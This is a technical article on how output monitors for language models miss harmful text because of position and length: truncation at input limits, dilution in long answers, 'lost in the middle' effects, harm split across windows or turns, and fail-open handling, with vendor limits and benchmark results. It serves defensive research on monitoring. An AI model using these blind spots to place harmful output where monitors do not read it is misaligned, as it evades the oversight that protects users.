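# Positional and length blind spots in monitors that read AI model outputs

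## What an output monitor reads and what counts as a blind spot

An output monitor is a program that reads a language model's answers and flags or blocks the harmful ones. Companies that offer language models to the public use monitors as a second layer of defence, after the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls that first layer brittle, because users have found many ways around it.

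A blind spot is a place in a model's output where harmful text reaches the user and the monitor either does not read it or reads it without changing its verdict. Harmful text can also escape a monitor because it is subtle, but text in a blind spot escapes because of its position, and the same monitor would easily flag it elsewhere.

### The path from model to user

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from all those before it. Long answers take time, so most services stream them, showing users the text as the model produces it. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out that parts of a streamed response can reach the user before any monitor has read them.

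A company can check a prompt before the model responds, but the prompt alone is a poor guide to whether the response will be harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% of all the prompts drew a harmful response from at least one model.

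A monitor can read a model's output at three stages. It can wait for the full answer and judge it whole, but this keeps the user waiting and uses compute to finish answers that the company then discards. A streaming monitor reads the output while the model is writing it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built one that runs in parallel with the model and scores each token as it appears. A monitor can also read the output after delivery, when it can no longer stop the text but can still find patterns of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems of this kind, which look across conversations for patterns that no single moment would reveal.

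When a model's output is streamed, the provider must either delay the text until it is checked or let users see some of it unchecked, and cloud providers leave part of this choice to their customers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a documentation page for the Amazon Bedrock service, describes two modes. In the default mode, the service holds back each chunk of text until it has been scanned. In the other, it delivers chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks further text once it finds a violation. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a documentation page from 2024, describes a similar pair of modes. For the faster one, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, but a user may already have read that text when the warning arrives. This is late detection rather than a blind spot, because the monitor does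 find the harm, but the effect on the user can be the same.

Large deployments combine several monitoring positions. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two of the models OpenAI released in July 2026, a fast classifier monitors the model while it writes. When the classifier detects signs of coming harm, the system pauses the stream, and a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue.

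### Guard models, judges and activation probes

Three kinds of program do most output monitoring. One is the guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually according to a written policy with fixed categories of harm. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are well-known examples.

A judge is a language model used to rate or compare responses, in live filtering or in evaluations. Judges also supply many of the labels researchers use to measure monitors, so their reliability matters. Mishra and colleagues checked their judge on 1,050 prompt-response pairs. It agreed with one human annotator on 95% of them and with the other on 93%, while the two humans agreed on 93%. Any measured error rate still depends on who labels the pairs, since the stricter human counted 103 as harmful and the judge counted 163.

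An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the monitored model instead of its text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that a probe adds little computation because the model already computes those states. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. A company can therefore run the probe on everything and use a larger monitor only for doubtful cases. When Cunningham and colleagues tried such a system on Anthropic's live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier.

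A monitor that reads text also has an input limit, the largest number of tokens it accepts in one pass. When a text exceeds the limit, the operator must split it, reject it or truncate it.

### View, cadence and scoring function

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three choices. The view is the part of the conversation that the monitor is given to read. The cadence is the set of points in the conversation at which it gives a verdict. The scoring function turns the contents of the view into a number, the suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold θ, and the monitor raises its first flag at

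t* = min { t in C : σ(t) ≥ θ },

where C is the cadence and σ(t) the score at point t. If no score reaches the threshold, the monitor never flags. Pramod and colleagues wrote the scheme for agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, and they count in messages. For a monitor that works during the writing, the same definitions hold with tokens in place of messages. The table describes six monitors in these terms.

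| Monitor | View | Cadence | Scoring function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message monitor (Pramod and colleagues) | The model's current message | Once per message from the model | A prompted language model rates the action from 1 to 10 |
| Sequential monitor (Pramod and colleagues) | The whole conversation so far | Every message | A prompted language model rates the intent of all the tasks together |
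| Guard models as Pramod and colleagues ran them | The whole conversation so far, as one block of text | Once per message from the model | Probability of the label "unsafe" |
| Partial-response monitor (Mishra and colleagues) | The prompt and the first part of the response | A few checkpoints | A classifier trained on full responses |
| Exchange classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | The prompt and the response so far | The prompt, then each batch of tokens | A fine-tuned language model |
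| Activation probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | The monitored model's internal states | Every token | A linear classifier with a moving average |

Some monitors do not read the model's answers at all. Several of those that Pramod and colleagues tested read only messages from the user and from tools. What a monitor reads can also vary by user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has widened the context of its monitoring for users it considers high-risk.

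### Two kinds of blind spot

A monitor flags a harmful passage only if the passage is in view when the monitor gives a verdict and raises the score to the threshold. In the first kind of blind spot, the harmful text is outside every view on which the monitor gives a verdict. In the second, the text is in view but the score stays below the threshold.

The timing of a monitor's verdicts matters to the first kind because a verdict at point t cannot cover anything the model writes after t. A monitor that gives its last verdict halfway through an answer does not check the second half.

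Which repair can work depends on whether the monitor received the text it missed. Improving the scoring function doesn't help with text that the monitor never receives. If the monitor already reads a harmful passage and lets it through, showing it more of the output doesn't help either, and may add harmless text that makes the passage harder to detect. An activation probe, for example, can run on every token that the monitored model processes, but Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts performed poorly on long ones. Some probes average their scores over the whole text, so a small harmful portion has little effect on the result.

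Four cases recur in the published work.

- Truncation means cutting off text that exceeds the monitor's input limit. Whatever stands beyond the cut is outside the view.
- Dilution is the weakening of a harmful passage's effect on the verdict as the share of harmless text grows. The passage is inside the view, so this is a failure of the score.
- An opening refusal can lead a monitor to classify a whole response as safe although harmful text follows. Usually the monitor has read both parts and the score is at fault. If it gives its only verdict on the opening, the harmful part lies outside the view.
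- Harm split over several turns, or decomposition, can be either kind. A monitor that reads one message at a time never has the whole task in view. A monitor that reads the full conversation has every piece, but its score may still fail to register what the pieces add up to.

A tester can distinguish the first three from ordinary failures of recognition by submitting the harmful passage alone. If the monitor flags it alone but misses it in place, position or length is responsible. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) built their benchmark in *LongGuard* on this principle. They took short samples with known labels from 17 existing test sets, embedded them in neutral text at different lengths and positions, and checked whether guard models still labelled them correctly. For decomposition, the tester must first put the pieces together, because each looks harmless by itself.

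A monitor's failure to recognise disguised or encoded content does not count as a positional or length blind spot, because such content is as hard to recognise at the top of a short answer as at the end of a long one. Disguising content also tends to make the answers the attacker gets less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

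Disguises and blind spots can overlap. Some disguised answers make sense only to a reader who also has the prompt, so a monitor that reads the answer alone lacks the information needed to decode them. Cunningham and colleagues replaced a pair of separate classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, with an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the input that produced it. Paid testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older pair, and found 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they found only two weaknesses in the exchange classifier.

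### Error rates and what a short test hides

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful items that a monitor flags, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Whether an item counts as harmless depends partly on the definition used. For example, Pramod and colleagues count a flag as false when the model refused the request at the first harmful step.

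Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues report recall with at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged. Companies allow far fewer false positives. Cunningham and colleagues' live system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

Monitors need low false-positive rates because harmful responses are rare. In the test set of Mishra and colleagues, 3.56% of 6,998 items were harmful. Their best classifier caught 88% of those, and its false-positive rate works out at about 1%, yet a quarter of the items it flagged were harmless. On real traffic, where harm is rarer still, the same rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

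The two kinds of blind spot enter these figures differently. Suppose that 1,000 harmful passages pass a monitor, that 90% of them fall inside its view, and that it flags 80% of those it reads. It reads 900 passages and flags 720. Total recall is

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72,

or 72%, and the false-negative rate is 28%. Of the 280 missed passages, the monitor never read 100, and it read the other 180 and let them through. A perfect scoring function would lift recall to 90% and no further.

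This monitor would score 80% on a test set of short texts, because every short text fits inside the view. Its total recall in live use may be lower than 72%, since that figure assumes the monitor does as well on long texts as on short ones, and dilution makes that doubtful. If it flagged only 60% of the passages it read in live use, total recall would be 54%.

According to Chen and colleagues, developers have trained and evaluated guard models almost exclusively on short text. Kramár and colleagues also kept long texts out of training, because of the expense, but they reported false negatives on long attacks separately. Evaluators can find a blind spot only by breaking down results in this way, by length and position.

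### When the monitor cannot inspect the text

A monitor sometimes produces no usable verdict because it is out of service, it is too slow, or the text is too long for it. A fail-open system then lets the text through, while a fail-closed system holds it back. Researchers in network intrusion detection were already debating this choice in 1998.

Microsoft documents a fail-open case in its Azure service. If the content filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message that the customer's software can check. The service stays available, but the customer has to check whether the output was filtered. A fail-closed design would make the product unavailable whenever the filter was down.

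Guard models add a less obvious case because they write their verdicts as text, which can be malformed. Chen and colleagues found that at 32,000 words, four of the guard configurations they tested gave unreadable verdicts on 6.5% to 39.7% of items. They counted each of these as an error. An operator instead has to decide whether to block or release the answer when the verdict is unreadable.

Truncation involves the same decision, but no error message shows that it was made. A monitor that cuts a long answer at its input limit still returns a normal verdict on the part it read. If the system then releases the whole answer, it has failed open for the part the monitor didn't read.

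## Text beyond the monitor's input limit

Language models can read and write far more text than many of their monitors accept. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.1, which accepts up to 400,000 tokens, with guard models that read 512 at a time. An exchange classifier reaches its input limit sooner than a monitor that reads only the answer, because the prompt also counts toward the limit.

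### Why monitors accept less text

A monitor runs on every request, so companies keep it small. According to Zhou and colleagues, guard models are typically much smaller than the models they protect and work within strict token budgets, to save money and time. Longer inputs take more of both. Most of these monitors are transformers, neural networks that compare the tokens in their window with one another, so doubling the window roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons.

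Customers who buy monitoring as a service also pay by length. According to *Azure AI Content Safety*, Microsoft charges for each text record of up to 1,000 characters, so checking a 30,000-character answer costs thirty times as much as checking a 1,000-character one.

Developers also train guard models mostly on short texts, as Chen and colleagues found, and have little reason to offer an input window much longer than the training examples. Even a monitor that accepts long text may never have been tested on it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives no input limit for the moderation model. The external test sets it lists contain tweets, posts from a hate forum, Reddit comments and other online comments. OpenAI also trained and tested the model on production data, but does not say how long those texts are.

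### Documented limits in 2026

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small classifiers with a 512-token window. They screen prompts and do not read answers. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's model card for the smaller one, they look only for explicit attempts to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Their window illustrates how little text a monitor can read at once, but it does not measure what output monitors miss.

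Most filters that providers sell for checking answers accept more text. Google Cloud publishes limits for its Model Armor service, and Microsoft's *Text Operations* gives one for Azure's text filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* give figures of a different kind. OpenAI's moderation guide gives no limit for text.

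| Monitor | What it reads | Documented limit | Documented handling of longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | Prompts | 512 tokens | Customer should split it |
| Model Armor harm filters (Google Cloud) | Prompts and answers | 65,536 tokens | Service reports a skipped check unless it finds a match |
| Azure text analysis (Microsoft) | Any text the customer sends | 10,000 characters per request | None given |
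| Bedrock content filters (AWS) | Prompts and answers | 200,000 characters per second | Customer should split it |
| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | Any text the customer sends | None given | None given |
| NeMo Guardrails, streaming (NVIDIA) | Answers during writing | 200 tokens per chunk by default | The next chunk takes it up |

Microsoft's limit is about 1,700 English words, or about 2,500 tokens by Google's rule of thumb of four characters per token. A long but ordinary answer can exceed that. Google's limit is about 262,000 characters by the same rule, the length of a short novel. The AWS figure limits how fast a customer can send text, and NVIDIA's sets the size of each piece, so neither caps the length of an answer.

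Filters within one service can have different limits. Model Armor's filter for sensitive data reads about 130,000 tokens, twice as many as its harm filters, while its filter for malicious links checks only the first 256 web addresses. Model Armor skips files above 4 megabytes. The limits also change over time. An earlier version of Google Cloud's page listed a limit of 10,000 tokens for the harm filters.

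Model Armor has no token limit for real-time streaming, but it does have one for buffered streaming. Google Cloud does not explain how much earlier text the real-time filter includes when it checks a new piece. The filter could therefore process a stream of any length while checking only a short stretch of text at a time, and it may never check the whole answer together.

### What a system can do with the excess

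The simplest choice is to drop the excess text, but this fails open if the system releases the full answer. Google Cloud used to drop excess text without an alert. Its *Model Armor overview*, an older page, warned that detection became less accurate beyond the limit, "but no error is returned". The service now returns a separate status, "execution skipped", when it finds no match in a text that exceeds the limit. Customers can therefore distinguish a clean result from an incomplete one, but software that blocks only on a reported match still fails open.

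Google Cloud can report a check as skipped even when a filter has found a match. Customers can write exclusion rules that exempt certain content from a filter, but the service applies these rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. If a longer text contains a match that no rule covers within those tokens, the service reports the check as skipped because it cannot confirm whether a rule applies later in the text. A customer who treats "skipped" as "clean" would then release text in which a filter had found a match.

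Customers sometimes truncate text themselves. *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, began when long texts sent to an older moderation model produced misleading errors about usage quotas. One developer split each text into pieces and kept the highest score from any piece. A collaborator shortened each rejected text until the service accepted it, so the end of the text went unchecked. Another participant suggested that developers could skip some checks without telling users when quotas got in the way.

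A system can also split the text into windows, score each one and flag the whole text if any window reaches the threshold. Meta recommends this for Prompt Guard and advises scanning the windows in parallel, so that the user waits for roughly the length of one scan. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes a gateway (a program between an application and its AI services) that splits long prompts at Microsoft's 10,000-character limit. Splitting lets the monitor read all of the text, but the system still lets harmful text through when no single window reveals the harm. Zhou and colleagues point out that combining separate scores cannot recover a meaning that depends on several windows.

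Summarising a long answer before the monitor reads it would give the monitor a rough view of the whole answer. Anything the summary omits would pass unchecked, and a summary might omit a brief harmful passage in a long, otherwise harmless text. The summariser's own input limit must also be large enough for the whole answer. Neither Meta nor AWS includes summarising in its advice on long inputs.

Sending the text to a larger monitor avoids this loss if that monitor can read the whole answer. The system then fails closed if it holds the answer back while the larger monitor works, and fails open otherwise. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) recommends a human reviewer or a judge as a fallback for cases the ordinary filter cannot catch, but it does not specify what the user sees in the meantime.

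A system that fails closed withholds every answer that exceeds the limit. Users then never receive text the monitor hasn't read, but the product can't deliver long harmless answers, which are far more common than harmful ones. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, an older page about an input filter, specifies an error for text above 10,000 characters, but the error doesn't itself withhold the text, and the customer's software determines what happens next. Some gateways make this a setting. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a documentation page for the AISIX gateway, describes one that blocks a request when the outside filter fails or takes too long.

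### Coverage and overlapping windows

If a monitor reads only the first W tokens of an answer that is L tokens long, its coverage is W/L. For a 512-token window and a 2,000-token answer, that is

512 / 2,000 = 0.256,

or about 26%. Suppose that harmful passages are equally likely to stand anywhere in the answer and that the monitor flags 80% of those it reads. Total recall on answers of this length is then about 0.256 × 0.80, or 20%.

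Several windows can cover the whole answer. If each window starts s tokens after the one before it, the number required is

n = 1 + ⌈(L − W) / s⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With windows that start 384 tokens apart, n is 1 + ⌈1,488 / 384⌉ = 5. The windows start at tokens 0, 384, 768, 1,152 and 1,536, and the fifth reaches past the end of the answer. Four windows placed end to end would also cover it, since 4 × 512 is 2,048. Overlap costs one more window here and gives the monitor about 26% more text to process.

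Overlapping the windows protects passages that would otherwise be split at a boundary. AWS warns that a critical piece of text can span two chunks, and each half may then look harmless. If 512-token windows are laid end to end, a boundary cuts through a 128-token passage in about a quarter of its possible positions (127 of every 512). If neighbouring windows share 128 tokens, any passage up to that length appears whole in at least one window. A longer passage may still be cut, so the overlap should be at least as long as the shortest stretch of text from which the monitor can recognise the harm. That length varies by subject, from one word for a slur to possibly several paragraphs for a set of instructions.

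By default, NVIDIA's streaming filter carries 50 tokens, perhaps two sentences, over from one chunk to the next. NVIDIA says that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the filter more context, while chunks of 128 shorten the delay but make it more likely to miss a violation that crosses a boundary. AWS advises developers to carry context over between batches, but its own sample code starts each batch afresh for simplicity. RageAgainstThePixel's independent programming library for OpenAI's services lets developers choose the chunk size and overlap, and it stops at the first flagged chunk.

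Small windows also increase the number of checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters for agents that stream their answers. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a scenario with the same interval in which 15 developers each generate 5,000 characters of code. Each developer's code triggers 100 checks, the group produces 1,500 checks per second, and the service begins to refuse requests. AWS bills a partial unit of 1,000 characters as a full one, so 100 checks of 50 characters are billed as 100 units, while five checks of 1,000 characters would be billed as five. A window chosen to reduce delay can therefore cause checks to fail, and the operator must then choose between failing open and failing closed.

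Some services report how much text they check. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a response that gives the number of characters guarded and the total number of characters. The total counts only what the customer submitted, so it would not reveal text that the customer's software had already cut off. In Microsoft's faster streaming mode, the service reports the filter's progress as a character position that never moves backwards, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends watching this position.

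### How false alarms add up

Each additional window gives the monitor another chance to flag a harmless text by mistake. If the false-positive rate per window is p and errors in different windows are independent, the rate for a text of n windows is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless windows (p = 0.1%), and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 0.5% of harmless texts that span five windows and 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6.2%, of those that span 64. Sixty-four windows of 512 tokens, placed end to end, cover 32,768 tokens, half of what Google's harm filters accept.

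The operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0016% per window, or one in 64,000, to bring the rate for the whole text back to 0.1%. Raising the threshold can achieve this, but it lowers recall. Short answers lose recall too, unless the operator sets a separate threshold for long texts.

Assuming that errors in different windows are independent is pessimistic, because windows from the same text share a subject and style, and overlapping windows share words. A monitor that mistakes one page of a toxicology textbook for harmful advice will probably flag the next page too, but the two errors produce only one wrongly flagged text. When errors cluster like this, the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged across 64 windows falls below 6.2%, though never below the 0.1% for a single window. The operator can find the actual rate only by testing the monitor on complete harmless texts of realistic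 length.

A second monitor can check the flagged windows before the system blocks anything. If it cleared nine in ten false alarms, the false alarm rate would fall from 6.2% to about 0.6%. It would also clear some real detections, so the operator must measure recall for the two stages together. The next section covers how much splitting improves recall on long texts.

### Documented limits and demonstrated misses

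A documented limit shows that a monitor can leave some text unread, but not that harmful text has reached users this way, because the provider may split long answers internally or use another monitor as well. To demonstrate a miss, a tester would have to try the same passage in a deployed product, first alone and then beyond the limit. There is no public evidence of this kind for the large providers' output filters in the table. Their documentation gives limits and procedures but no error rates for text beyond the limit.

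The closest public case involves an Azure service that checks whether an answer is supported by its source documents. Microsoft documented a limit of 7,500 characters for the service. In *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, J C (2025) reported that a preview version detected the problem in a test text of 750 characters but returned an ordinary negative result at 751. It returned a length error only above 7,500. This is one customer's report about a tool that does not look for harmful content, so it is weak evidence about harm filters. It still illustrates why an operator should test a filter well below its documented limit as well as on both sides of it, because the effective limit here was a tenth of the published one and text between the two limits produced no error.

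## Harmful passages surrounded by long harmless text

A monitor can read an entire answer and still miss a harmful passage because the passage is only a small part of the text. Chen and colleagues measured this effect, called dilution, with their LongGuard benchmark on texts of 256 to 32,768 words.

### Separating dilution from length

Chen and colleagues surrounded each test sample with pieces of Wikipedia articles, after discarding every piece that any of a panel of guard models flagged. They placed each sample at the beginning, the end, or one of three points in between. The texts came in eight lengths, starting at 256 words and doubling each time. Of the benchmark's 30,400 texts, 17,600 contain a harmful sample, and 11,200 test the monitoring of responses rather than prompts.

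Chen and colleagues ran 13 guard models on these texts. Two of the models, both from the Qwen3Guard family, can also label a text "controversial". They scored these two in both a strict and a loose mode, which makes 15 configurations in total.

Adding harmless text around a harmful passage makes the passage a smaller share of the whole and gives the guard more text to process. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues built a control set of 8,800 texts in which they repeated the harmful sample until it filled the whole length. The harmful share is 100% at every length, so any fall in recall must come from length alone.

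### How far recall fell

Mean unsafe recall fell 50.9 percentage points, from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. In the control it fell 17.9 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%. If the two effects add up, dilution accounts for the other 33 points, or about two-thirds of the loss.

These means cover the 13 models with Qwen3Guard in strict mode. With the two loose configurations included, the mean falls from 73.1% to 23.0%.

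The guards also detected less when the harmful sample was a smaller share of the text. They flagged 83.5% of harmful responses when the sample made up at least half of the text, and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. For harmful prompts, the rates were 73.7% and 31.7%.

The share of harmless texts that the guards correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points on average. Long filler therefore pushed most guards towards the verdict "safe". Results varied widely between guards, as a selection of nine configurations shows.

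| Guard | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 | Recall at 32,768 | False positives at 32,768 | Unreadable verdicts at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 20.1% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
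| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 43.1% | 39.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Mean recall fell at every step, which Chen and colleagues describe as a monotonic decline, but some guards' recall rose at longer lengths. NemotronGuardV2's recall was lowest at 4,096 words and then recovered by eight points. Recall for NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 rose slightly between 16,384 and 32,768 words.

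Some of these figures are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable verdict as an error, either a miss on a harmful text or a false alarm on a harmless one. WildGuard's recall of 0.1% therefore doesn't distinguish harmful texts it passed from those for which it gave no usable answer. An operator who blocked every text with an unreadable verdict would stop more harmful text than the table suggests, but would also block a lot of harmless text.

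GPT-OSS-SafeGuard held up best, but it flagged about a fifth of harmless texts at every length. Some of those texts come from test sets designed to provoke false alarms, so its rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

A guard's score on short texts does not predict how well it detects harmful passages in long ones. WildGuard was slightly ahead of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words but caught almost none of the harmful passages at the longest length. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a similar split among seven monitors of AI agents, tested on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them were near-perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones.

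General-purpose models also detect harmful text less reliably when more harmless text surrounds it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open-weight models numbered lists of sentences from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and asked which sentences were harmful. Most lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and two of the models also received lists of up to 30,000 tokens. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision (the share of flagged sentences that are harmful).

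They also varied prevalence, the harmful share of the text, from 5% to 50%. The models best balanced detecting harmful sentences with correctly labeling harmless ones at about 25%. Above that, they found a still larger share of the harmful sentences but began to mislabel more of the harmless ones.

The models often flagged roughly the right number of sentences but chose the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a long list helps a model estimate how much harm to expect but doesn't help it find where the harm is. This error might matter less for a monitor that only gives one verdict on the whole text than for one that must point to the harmful part.

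Added text can also change verdicts without steady dilution. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents to help a model answer. Adding one retrieved document changed many guard verdicts, and adding further documents changed few more. This looks more like a reaction to an unfamiliar kind of input than the gradual loss in LongGuard.

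### Where the passage stands

The position of the harmful passage mattered more in longer texts. For prompts in LongGuard, mean recall was 6.7 points higher at the two ends than at the three middle positions at 256 words, and 30.9 points higher at 16,384 words. For responses, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points. Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle", and language models also show it in other tasks that require finding something in a long text.

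In responses of every length, guards detected harm best at the beginning. Recall at the end dropped to about the level of the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that guards look for cues mainly at the start of the model's reply. In prompts, the advantage of the end position collapsed at the longest length, with recall for harm at the end falling from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768.

NemotronReasoning, GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard account for much of the effect. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, each showed a gap of 38 to 44 points between detection of harmful passages at the ends of the text and in the middle. WildGuard and ShieldGemma showed almost no gap because they missed nearly all harmful passages, regardless of position.

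Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found detection best at the beginning, but in their test it was worst at the end, except that Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three datasets. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Ghorbanpour and Fraser's position test used 1,500-token lists in which a quarter of the text was harmful and all the harmful sentences were in the same third, whereas LongGuard moves one passage through texts of up to 32,768 words. Neither study gives a reason to expect that a guard will detect harmful text as well at the end of a long answer as at the start.

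### Artificial texts and real answers

Real answers usually keep to one subject, unlike a toxic passage placed in the middle of unrelated encyclopedia articles. Chen and colleagues tested part of this difference by using filler on the same topic as the passage. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher on average than with random filler. They suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the subject. Guards may therefore detect harmful text slightly more easily in real answers than in most of the benchmark.

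They also tested six guards on 2,400 new texts that replaced the English Wikipedia filler with real chat conversations, source code, or Chinese text. Mean recall fell with all three, though by different amounts, from 68.7% to 27.3% with chat conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% with source code, and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese text.

None of these tests covers a long answer in which a model gradually builds up to harmful advice, with the harmful content spread over many paragraphs that depend on earlier ones. A larger share of the text is then harmful than when a single passage is hidden, which should help the monitor, but each part may be less obviously harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser, who drew their sentences at random, point out that incoherent text may even be easier for models because there is no narrative to follow. The size of the effect on natural long answers is still unknown,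 and Chen and colleagues list such data as future work.

### From attention to verdict

Most guard models give their verdict at the last token of their input. At that point the model collects information from all the earlier tokens through attention, a mechanism that assigns each of them a weight. A function called softmax computes the weights from scores:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ),

where zⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ its weight. The weights always add up to 1, so every harmless token takes a little weight away from the harmful ones, even if its own score is low.

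A toy calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that a text contains 100 harmful tokens and that each weighs 7.4 times as much as a harmless one, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. Among 150 harmless tokens, the harmful passage holds

(100 × 7.4) / (100 × 7.4 + 150) = 0.83,

or 83% of the attention. Among 31,900 harmless tokens, it holds

(100 × 7.4) / (100 × 7.4 + 31,900) = 0.023,

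or about 2%. The passage has not changed, and neither has the model's preference for it over any single harmless token.

Veličković and colleagues had already proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that softmax attention must spread out in this way as inputs grow. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the condition for preventing it. If k of n tokens matter and together must keep a share c of the attention, the score gap Δ has to satisfy

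Δ ≥ ln( (n − k)/k × c/(1 − c) ).

The required gap grows with the logarithm of the length. To keep 83% of the weight on the harmful tokens among 31,900 harmless ones, the gap in the toy example would have to rise from 2 to about 7.4, making each harmful token weigh roughly 1,570 times as much as a harmless one. Training only on short texts does not require a guard to learn such a large gap.

In the six guards Chen and colleagues studied, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words. This drop is much smaller than in the toy calculation, which treats all attention as one mechanism with a fixed preference. Real models have hundreds of attention heads, units that each compute their own weights, and part of their attention always goes to fixed text such as the guard's instructions.

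The guard computes one score for "unsafe" and one for "safe", and the higher score determines its verdict. As the harmful passage received less attention, the margin of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank. In several guards it fell below zero for many of the harmful texts, so the guards labeled those texts safe. In the control, where nothing diluted the passage, attention on the harmful text rose with length and the margin showed no general decline.

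Longer texts could lower attention, margin and recall separately, without one causing the next. Chen and colleagues therefore controlled for length across the 48 combinations of guard and length. The correlation was still 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and recall. They call this consistent with a causal chain but not proof of one.

Two experiments support the chain more directly. When Chen and colleagues hid the filler from the guards and left only the harmful passage visible, recall on long texts rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of filler visible instead, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful passage remains. The guards still flagged 24.0% of the texts as unsafe with the harmful passage hidden, so some of the detections counted in the other recall figures for long texts may be general over-flagging.

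The second experiment increased the attention that selected heads gave to the harmful passage. These heads, 5% of the total, had consistently attended more to harmful passages than to filler at every length. Recall rose by up to 6.4 points, whereas the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The gain is small compared with the loss from dilution, so the selected heads explain only part of that loss.

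### Splitting, sharpening and choosing by length

Splitting a text into segments, the usual remedy when it exceeds the input limit, also counters dilution, because the harmful passage makes up a larger share of what the guard reads at once. Chen and colleagues used segments of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if any segment was unsafe. Their segments do not overlap, unlike the windows in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026).

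A second repair, sharpening, leaves the text whole and changes the selected attention heads. It divides their scores by a number τ between 0 and 1 before the softmax, which widens the gap between high and low scores. In the toy calculation, τ = 0.5 doubles the gap, so each harmful token gets about 55 times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful passage's share of attention, among 31,900 harmless tokens, then rises from 2% to about 15%. Sharpening doesn't require knowing where the passage is, because the selected heads already give it higher scores.

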